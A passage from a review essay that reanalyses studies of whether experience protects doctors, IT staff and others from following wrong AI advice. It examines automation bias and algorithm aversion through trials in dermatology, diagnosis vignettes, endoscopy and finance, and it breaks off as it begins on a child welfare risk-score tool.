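Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, make a stronger claim for experience. They conclude that wrong advice misled lay people but had little effect on physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The preprint describes two experiments:

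- In the first, 623 lay people read a short tutorial and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two.
- In the second, 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. They had hundreds of skin diseases to choose from. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students.

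The AI's help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but when the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation the system gave. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 points, and when the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most.

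Xu and colleagues infer that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". Lead author Orson Xu explains in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation. A lay person may use the same explanation to form their initial opinion.

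Experienced clinicians may be misled less by wrong advice, but the comparison between physicians and lay people can't establish this. The researchers note that the two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different. The physicians' accuracy also could not have fallen far. Even if they had abandoned every correct diagnosis, it would have fallen by only 11.5 points on average, less than the smallest fall among lay people.

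Suppose instead that physicians gave up right answers as readily as lay people did. When lay people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points from around 70%, so they lost about a fifth of their right answers. Physicians started at 11.5%, so losing a fifth would lower their accuracy by just over two points, assuming that average unaided accuracy also applies to the photographs the AI got wrong. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from no fall at all. The results would therefore have looked much the same even if physicians had been as deferential as lay people.

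Another problem is that accuracy doesn't register a change from one wrong diagnosis to another. Almost nine in ten of the diagnoses physicians made before seeing the advice were wrong. A physician who replaced one of these with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI scored zero both times.

Physicians were certainly willing to take the AI's suggestions. With the AI's help, the share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so they must often have added a disease they hadn't thought of. They may well have added the AI's wrong suggestions too. Xu's explanation is also hard to reconcile with such low unaided accuracy, because the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

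Comparing the physicians with the medical students is fairer, since both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, years of experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

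These differences are in the direction expected if the claim about experience is true, but they are modest, and the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time, given two or three cases in which the AI is wrong, would get all of them wrong about three times in four and would then count as deferential. A more skilled group will therefore look less deferential even if it treats advice the same way.

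The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians were about 19 points less accurate without help than other physicians, because some of that difference follows from the definition of deferential. Xu and colleagues take the finding to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. The finding is more convincing for lay people. They were right about 70% of the time alone, so those who ignored the AI would rarely miss both of their wrongly advised cases. Deferential lay people were 65.8% accurate without help, compared with 72.5% for the others.

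Deference did not fall steadily with years of experience. Among physicians and students together, people with 10 to 20 years' experience were about 16 points less likely to be deferential than people with one to three years. People with more than 20 years' experience did not differ detectably from those with one to three.

Some of the photographs fit the idea that people can recognise an unusual case. The AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people tended to do better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. The researchers noticed this pattern by looking at examples, so it is mainly a lead for further work.

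### Explanations and the order of advice

Xu and colleagues also varied what participants saw. Some got only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also got a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for it.

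| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. For physicians they refer to the first diagnosis.

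The displays that helped lay people most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Like the used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, lay people seem mostly to have become more willing to agree with the AI. Written explanations still gave them the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, but only because the AI was right five times out of six.

The extra harm from written explanations is less certain than it looks in the table. When the AI was wrong, the difference between a written explanation and the prediction alone could be due to chance. However, the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

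The explanations supported the AI's diagnosis with real but ambiguous features more often than with features that weren't there, which were rare. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and the tutorial had taught participants to look for it, but someone who had learned the rule ten minutes earlier could not judge how much asymmetry is normal.

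Lay people also didn't seem to notice when an explanation was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among poorly rated explanations of right predictions, the written ones raised lay people's accuracy roughly 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar photographs did. Poor written explanations could also persuade people to accept wrong predictions.

Physicians showed the reverse order, gaining the most from the bare prediction and the least from written explanations. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without any explanation. But the eight-point difference between the bare prediction and written explanations was not statistically significant, so the evidence that explanations made physicians less accurate is weak. One apparent benefit of written explanations was that physicians who received them were more confident when they were right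 than when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy). Without the AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (0.08).

The timing of the advice mattered less than the researchers' recommendations imply. In half of the experimental conditions, people had to answer before they saw the AI's advice. In the other half, they saw the advice with the photograph, then were asked to review their answer once the advice was hidden. Final accuracy differed by only half a point for lay people and two points for physicians.

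More people counted as deferential when the advice came first, but none of the increases was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Before adjustment, the increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people. Among physicians, it was largest with written explanations, at 19 points before adjustment and about 12 after. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the increases clear evidence that clinicians should make their own diagnosis first.

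Asking clinicians for a judgement before showing them advice keeps that judgement independent, but it is not enough to prevent overreliance. The Swedish doctors and students judged every eardrum before they saw any advice, and they still gave up more than half of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

### What experience was worth

The X-ray, mammogram and eardrum trials support the weakest version of the claim, that more experienced reviewers make more accurate decisions with the same system. In each trial, the group with the most experience or specialist training did best when the advice was wrong and at least as well as the others when it was right. Its advantage therefore did not come simply from rejecting more advice overall, although specialists sometimes do reject correct advice. The skin trial's comparison of physicians with students provides weaker evidence for the same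 claim.

The same trials are also evidence that experience alone isn't enough. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses they were shown for chest X-rays. Mammogram readers with more than 15 years' experience on average were wrong more often than right when the system was wrong, and the most experienced Swedish doctors gave up nearly half of their correct answers. Experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't remove it. In the one trial where we can separate resisting wrong advice from reading the images better to begin with, most of the benefit of experience came from better reading.

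## Does experience protect doctors from wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment in described cases?

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of an X-ray can look at the X-ray again, but often there is no image. The doctor can then check the advice only against the patient's history, some examination findings, a few test results and their own knowledge of disease. Researchers study such decisions with written case descriptions, called vignettes, or with simulated patients.

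### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In a trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, NEJM AI, 2026). All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output. They could open ChatGPT's advice on each vignette, or ignore it and use ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three vignettes. The other half got error-free advice.

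Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They graded the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Physicians who received error-free advice named the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the planted errors.

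These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the error group were right. If both groups did equally well on the vignettes with correct recommendations, the adjusted fall on the three with planted errors was about 28 points, and physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some avoided the errors because they never saw them.

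The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows that both groups had access to AI advice. The 14-point gap therefore measures the difference between wrong and right advice, not the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice. If the physicians would have scored 75% alone, for example, the errors would have lowered the error group's score by only a point or two, and most of the gap would be help that group didn't get.

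Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information. A doctor who read the same wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might do just as badly. To test this, the trial would need a group that read the same flawed text under a colleague's name. It would also need a group without advice, to show how much harm the errors did. Gaube and colleagues varied the stated source of their X-ray advice and found no significant difference in accuracy, which supports the objection. But the objection is about whether to call the effect automation bias. If doctors follow wrong information from any source, their experience isn't enough to make their decisions accurate.

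*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why a comparison group without advice matters. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A separate AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctor saw them in only about half, chosen at random.

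When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Doctors therefore often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its answer, and a study without the hidden condition would have counted those mistakes as overreliance. Seeing the wrong suggestion may have added about 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so it may have added nothing.

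The AI's help raised accuracy most, by about 35 points, among the quarter of doctors who did worst without it. The best quarter showed no clear change. The doctors were ranked by skill, not years of practice, and chance probably exaggerates the difference in improvement. Each doctor had only 5 to 13 consultations without the AI, so one who happened to do badly in those would land in the bottom quarter and then seem to improve with help.

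### Were the most experienced physicians more vulnerable?

LaPresse, an Italian news agency, reports on a letter to NEJM AI in which Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda discuss the 44-physician trial. According to Ciccozzi, physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the errors than their younger colleagues, so clinical experience doesn't protect against blind trust in AI.

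We can learn very little from a trial this small about whether the errors harmed experienced physicians more. The researchers planned for 50 physicians, which they calculated was enough to detect an 8-point difference between the two groups. Answering this question means comparing two such differences, each based on fewer people. Even if half the physicians had more than ten years' experience, this would double the uncertainty, so the trial could have reliably detected only a gap of about 16 points or more. That would be the gap if, for example, the errors lowered experienced physicians' scores by 22 points and the others' by 6. If only 11 of the 44 physicians were that experienced, only five or six of them would have received the flawed advice.

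Experienced physicians may also have opened ChatGPT more often, or had more right answers to lose. The reported result is a reason to run a larger trial. It gives no support to the idea that experience protects, but it is far too weak to show that experience makes doctors easier to mislead. (Branda adds that AI training doesn't protect doctors either, but everyone in the trial had taken the course, so there was nobody to compare them with.)

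### A warning about doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce the harm. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again planting errors in the advice for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case.

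The light's color depended on the average confidence of three language models. It was red when that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when the average reached 100%, and orange in between, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), a site that lists clinical trials.

Physicians who got the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference is an average over right and wrong advice, so they may have rejected more errors, made better use of correct advice, or both. Either way, the physicians' medical knowledge had left room for improvement, and other models, not clinical experience, indicated which advice to doubt.

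The warnings might work less well in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, similar models may make it too, and the light could then be green.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Doctors often find out whether a treatment worked, so they might discover for themselves that an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, who averaged about 12 years' experience.

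Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

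| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

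In the first experiment, the labels looked right because the physicians gave the drug to more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive". At the rates in the table, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries under each label would have seen apparent support for the AI. To find the error, physicians had to compare only the treated patients under each label, and 70% of those recovered whatever their label.

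Even that comparison was noisy. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the two recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance. A physician who began by trusting the labels could reasonably have kept some of that trust. But chance would have made each label look better equally often, so it can't explain why the average rating was 18.5 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients.

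If the physicians had not made this mistake and had given the drug to "less sensitive" patients as often as to the others, about five more of every 30 would have recovered.

In the second experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the drug did nothing, even though the evidence was clearer. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. That should have been enough to rule out a strong effect.

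Vinas and colleagues suggest that several biases combined. The physicians accepted the AI's label by default and used the drug mostly where they expected it to work. Because they often gave the drug and patients often recovered, the two seemed connected, even though patients recovered just as often without it. Physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more effective, with a correlation of 0.57 for "less sensitive" patients in the second experiment, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. In both experiments, the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. We would expect this if physicians judged the drug mainly by the patients they had treated.

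The study is a weak test of domain experience. The researchers invented the disease so that the physicians' prior knowledge couldn't affect their answers, but this also removed the knowledge that is supposed to help them catch errors. The physicians could rely only on a general ability to learn from outcomes. Medical practice doesn't seem to teach this ability, since anonymous internet users had made the same mistakes on a very similar task in an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues. Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how many years they had practised, but didn't report whether the more experienced ones did better.

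The researchers acknowledge that the physicians may have followed the AI because of how doctors are trained. Doctors work with classification systems that others have already tested, and they are trained not to depart from these without a strong reason. Nobody had told the physicians whether this AI was experimental or proven. Following it at first may have been sensible for someone who knew nothing about the disease. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because they had seen 60 outcomes by then.

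### Suggested diagnoses of autism

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training with 10 trainees. Each participant read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software marked behaviours that matched the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the suggestion was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong, and most of that gap came from the trainees.

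| Clinicians | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031), and Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias. But the last column contains only ten decisions, four of them correct. If the correct decisions were distributed at random among the ten, all four would be the trained clinicians' about one time in 14. The significance test also treats the decisions as independent, although each clinician made several and many clinicians judged the same children.

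The ten decisions were about only two children. In one child's record, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence saying that the child had autism, which was the right answer. The other four decisions were about the second child, and in those, two trained clinicians were right and two trainees were wrong.

The two groups were about equally accurate without the software (68% and 65%), so the trainees were not obviously worse at the task. The result is consistent with the image trials but adds very little to them. Doctors who have completed their training do not necessarily have long experience, and about four in five participants were 40 or younger.

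As in the Swedish eardrum study, confidence did not indicate whether the advice had misled someone. On a scale from 0 to 2, clinicians' confidence averaged 1.40 after wrong suggestions and 1.31 after right ones.

### Familiar patients

Doctors have resisted wrong advice better when they knew the condition well. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care physicians, half with less than five years' experience, treated simulated patients with advice from an AI. They stopped 83% of its unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. Their discrimination score (d′) was about 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray trial. Junior physicians tended to stop recommendations less often than senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

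The errors may have been easy for almost any intensive care doctor to spot, in which case extra years of experience would help little. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a similar simulation in which the patients had common forms of sepsis. When the researchers tried out the cases on other doctors, the doctors' judgments of whether the recommendations were safe or unsafe showed 93% agreement with the researchers' own.

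Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, set a harder test by giving 228 critical care physicians in the United States six complex treatment decisions. The advice came from an AI that had performed worse on complex cases in past patients' records. Physicians who always followed its recommendations would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendations in their simplest form chose it 56.3% of the time. They corrected a lot of bad advice, but still missed the best treatment in more than four decisions out of ten.

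### Why experience might protect less

No study of described cases shows as clear a benefit from experience as the mammogram trial. This may be because the studies were small or didn't compare doctors by experience, but there are also reasons experience could help less when there is no image.

One is that a language model gives its reasons in fluent, confident prose. Branda told LaPresse that people mistake this fluency for competence. Some of the trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, shared this worry, and some thought less experienced doctors would be more susceptible. These are opinions, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

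A direct test would give some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a single line and others the same diagnosis as a well-written argument. Xu and colleagues' skin trial came close to this, but its comparison of written explanations with predictions alone was inconclusive.

Unfamiliar treatments are another possible reason, because a doctor has less knowledge to check the advice against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The intensive care physicians did well with a disease they treat regularly, while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments did badly with a fictional one. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and none of these studies gave the same doctors both familiar and unfamiliar treatments, so this explanation is also untested.

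Finally, doctors may not have formed their own judgement before they saw the advice. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw the AI's label before each decision and at first had no other information. Those in the 44-physician trial could open ChatGPT's advice before thinking about the case. Researchers have tested this explanation only with images, where the skin and eardrum trials suggest that answering first gives little protection. If the same is true of described cases, asking doctors to decide first would prevent little of the harm.

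## Do experienced people reject correct advice?

When a system is usually right, a reviewer can lose more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gain by catching errors. Experience could therefore lower accuracy if it makes people less willing to take advice, even if it also makes them better at spotting errors.

### Forecasts by national security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found this reluctance when they compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 lay people recruited online. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers.

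The researchers measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who says 40%, sees advice of 80% and moves to 50% has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when both groups had advice from the algorithm.

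The professionals discounted human advice too, so their behaviour seems to reflect confidence in their own judgement more than a dislike of algorithms. The accuracy result also depends on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and they were imposed on 29 December. Feedback in geopolitics is slow and unclear, so years in the job may not have made these professionals better forecasters.

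### A tool for IT support

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, tried to reconcile findings like this with the view that experience helps people catch errors. They argue that experience increases both people's ability to judge a tool's advice and their aversion to it. Ability rises quickly in the first years and then levels off, while aversion is stronger among people with long experience. The benefit of a tool should therefore follow an inverted U, rising with experience, peaking when another year adds as much aversion as ability, and then falling.

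They tested the theory at a large Indian technology company that was trying out a tool for its IT support staff. Staff normally handle a ticket (a report of a technical problem) by searching more than 7,000 sets of instructions for the right one and following it. The search can take half an hour. The tool listed the most likely instructions, using a model trained on over a million tickets. The worker picked a set and checked details such as the server address, and the software carried out the steps. A worker who didn't trust any of the options could release the ticket to be solved by hand later.

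Of the 154 staff who volunteered, 153 took part. After an hour's training, they had four hours to solve eight tickets. Most solved four tickets by hand and the same four with the tool, with details such as user names changed. The order of the two methods was random. The tool's top suggestion was right for about 90% of tickets, but participants weren't told this.

Overall, the tool made no clear difference. Participants solved 70% of tickets with it and 68% by hand. But the effect varied greatly with experience.

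| IT experience | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect of the tool, first attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21* | −29* |
| 4–6 years | +16* | −1 |
| 7–9 years | +20* | +21* |
| 10 years or more | −5 | +5 |

The numbers are percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. Across all tickets, only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool, as the theory predicts.

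The last column leaves out tickets that a participant had already attempted by the other method. It compares different people, so it is less precise. It also supports the theory less well, because the gain among workers with four to six years' experience disappears and the drop from +21 to +5 between the two most experienced groups could be due to chance. The harm to the newest staff is the best-supported result. It surprised the researchers, who had expected these workers to benefit less but not to do worse.

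According to log files, participants lost the benefit of the tool by rejecting correct suggestions more often than they fixed wrong ones. They rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and replaced a wrong one with the right instructions on 3.6%, a ratio of about four to one. In 79% of the mistaken rejections, they released the ticket without choosing any instructions.

The least and most experienced workers both released many tickets, apparently for different reasons. New staff released harder tickets, which took colleagues of the same grade about nine minutes longer to solve than the tickets the new staff attempted. There was no such difference for the most experienced workers. When workers attempted a ticket with the tool, those with more experience were more likely to solve it.

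Allen and Choudhury conclude that the most experienced staff were the best able to use the tool but often refused to. This is plausible, but workers chose which tickets to attempt. If experienced staff released tickets when the suggestions looked doubtful, their success with the rest would partly reflect which tickets they kept.

In interviews, new staff said they had released tickets because they didn't know enough to judge the suggestion. Senior staff said the tool gave them too little information. It showed only a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", and they knew that a change to one system could disrupt others. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience (a runbook is a set of instructions). Another said a runbook could bring down a key server, a risk that an inexperienced employee would never consider. Allen and Choudhury inferred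 from the interviews that senior staff felt more accountable for what happened after they accepted a suggestion.

The researchers could not randomly assign experience, and the company gave each of its three staff grades a different pool of tickets. Most participants solved the same tickets with and without the tool, so the different pools would distort the result only if the tool suited some pools better than others. The tool's top suggestion was about equally accurate in all three pools, and the inverted U also appeared within the middle grade alone.

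However, the company normally sends senior staff tickets that are harder or need higher permissions. If their tickets in the experiment were also riskier, that could explain some of their caution. The participants were all between 23 and 35 and had at most 15 years' experience, so the study doesn't cover people late in their careers.

### Doctors who kept their own answers

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 doctors judged videos of the condition, first alone and then with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. In the original trial, the system alone detected 92% of the cancers and precancerous lesions and correctly cleared 69% of the other videos (Meinikheim and colleagues, 2024).

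In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the AI was right and the doctor's final answer was wrong. In 154 of these, the doctor had also been wrong before seeing the advice. When interviewers later asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

When the AI was right in Roser and colleagues' study, experts gave a wrong final answer in 46 of 240 decisions and non-experts in 119 of 640 (19% for both). These counts give little support to their conclusion that experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The difference they report concerns only decisions where the AI was right and the doctor changed their answer. Experts changed from right to wrong in 5 of 21 of these decisions, and non-experts in 6 of 76. In those 11 cases the AI had agreed with the doctor's first answer, so the doctor may have seen the video differently the second time.

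A better test of reluctance is how often doctors who were wrong at first accepted the right advice. Experts did so in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The non-experts averaged ten years of clinical practice and the experts 15, so neither group was inexperienced. The number of experts is also uncertain, because the paper lists four but its counts fit six experts and 16 non-experts who each judged 47 videos.

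Experts sometimes take good advice readily. Mizutani, Tsuji and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists*, asked 14 experts and 12 less experienced doctors to find early cancers and other growths in images of the stomach. With the AI's help, the share of growths found rose from 66% to 84% among experts and from 61% to 80% among the others. Both groups found about half of the growths they would have missed alone. Everyone saw the images without AI first, so a second look may account for some of the gain. But the experts showed no sign of being more averse to the AI than the less experienced doctors.

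Dermatologists were much harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 223 dermatologists that Liu later reanalysed. Participants rated each skin lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a rating from a simulated AI, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate.

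The dermatologists were right about 64% of the time alone and 65% with the AI. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases, compared with an average of 34% in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed. The scoring somewhat exaggerates their resistance because it counted ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after correct advice that a lesion was malignant got no credit. But participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice on average, so most of the resistance was real.

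More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight. Twenty more years of experience would, by lowering trust, reduce that weight by only about 0.02, from an average of about 0.1. More experience also made dermatologists slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Yet years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after the advice. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained about as little from the AI as those with less. If the more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less because they thought they were better at the task, these results don't support that belief.

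### People who consider themselves experts

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people who feel expert would accept more advice if they received less of it. In their online experiment, 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance. Some received AI advice every time. The others were told that the AI would advise only when its input would help, but it actually withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers chose at random.

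In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Among people who always received advice, those who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the recommended option 38% of the time, while the others did so 73% of the time. Among people for whom the AI had sometimes withheld advice, the rates were 53% and 68%. The increase among self-rated experts differed significantly from the change among the others.

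Many of these refusals did no harm, because every decision had two equally good options and a participant might already have chosen one. But self-rated experts also refused advice that would have corrected them. Among those who always received advice, acceptance after a poor first choice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. Among those who sometimes received no advice from the AI, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The fall from 57% to 41% is not statistically significant by itself, but the gap between the two groups later in the experiment is.

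Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but in the researchers' analysis the reduced effort accounted for only about two percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. The AI also never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether withholding some advice would make people better at telling good advice from bad or just more likely to accept it. Self-rated expertise also isn't the same as domain experience. Participants' ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to the withholding, but their accuracy before they saw advice didn't.

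### Bias or good sense?

Discounting a model's advice is sensible for someone who is more accurate than the model. We can use the Barrett's and dermatology studies to check whether the doctors were more accurate than the AI. The table covers only cases where either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| Doctors | Cases | AI was right | Doctor kept their answer | Doctor was right when they kept it |
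|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 1,953 | 71% | 89% | 28% |
| Barrett's experts | 75 | 76% | 72% | 24% |
| Barrett's non-experts | 235 | 78% | 64% | 25% |

All three groups usually kept their own answer, and when they did, they were wrong about three times in four. Doctors would have been right much more often if they had mostly rejected the advice because of strong evidence about a particular patient, which can be a good reason to reject advice from a more accurate system. The Barrett's experts kept their answers somewhat more often than the non-experts, with no better results.

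The doctors may have disliked algorithms, but they may instead have overestimated their own accuracy. A dermatologist who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time would reasonably discount a system that is right 80% of the time. Others may have doubted that the system was as accurate as the researchers claimed, which is reasonable for someone who has never used it.

The IT workers had a better reason to reject correct suggestions, because a wrong decision could lose far more time than a correct one saved. If a correct suggestion saves 30 minutes and nine in ten suggestions are correct, accepting them is worthwhile only if a wrong one wastes less than four and a half hours on average. Most wrong runbooks might do no damage, but one that took down a key server could take far longer than that to put right. The experiment counted a released ticket as a failure, although in normal work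 someone would solve it by hand later. Senior staff may therefore have been sensibly giving up some speed for safety, which the researchers scored as a mistake.

To separate bias from good sense, a study would need to record each reviewer's answer and confidence before the advice, and how serious each kind of mistake would be. It should also tell reviewers how accurate they and the system have been on similar cases. If experienced people reject correct advice because they misjudge their own accuracy or the system's, this information should make them reject less of it. If they are protecting themselves or others from serious errors, they should reject more advice when a mistake could do great harm and accept it when a mistake would do little.

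The study could then compare experienced and less experienced people who are equally accurate alone and face the same consequences for their decisions. If the experienced people rejected more correct advice without also rejecting more incorrect advice, that would be good evidence of bias. Presenting the same advice to some of them as a colleague's would show whether the bias was against algorithms or against advice from anyone.

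## Does experience help in public services, education, finance and other fields?

Some studies outside medicine, such as those of child welfare staff and reviewers of classified documents, include only experienced people. They can show whether experience is enough for accurate decisions, but not whether it helps. Studies of judges, tutors, investors and people trained in entomology compare groups with different levels of experience, although some define experience loosely.

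### A fault in child welfare scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for the call workers who answer its child welfare hotline and decide whether to send someone to investigate a family. The tool used public records to estimate how likely each child was to be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. It showed the worker the highest risk score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

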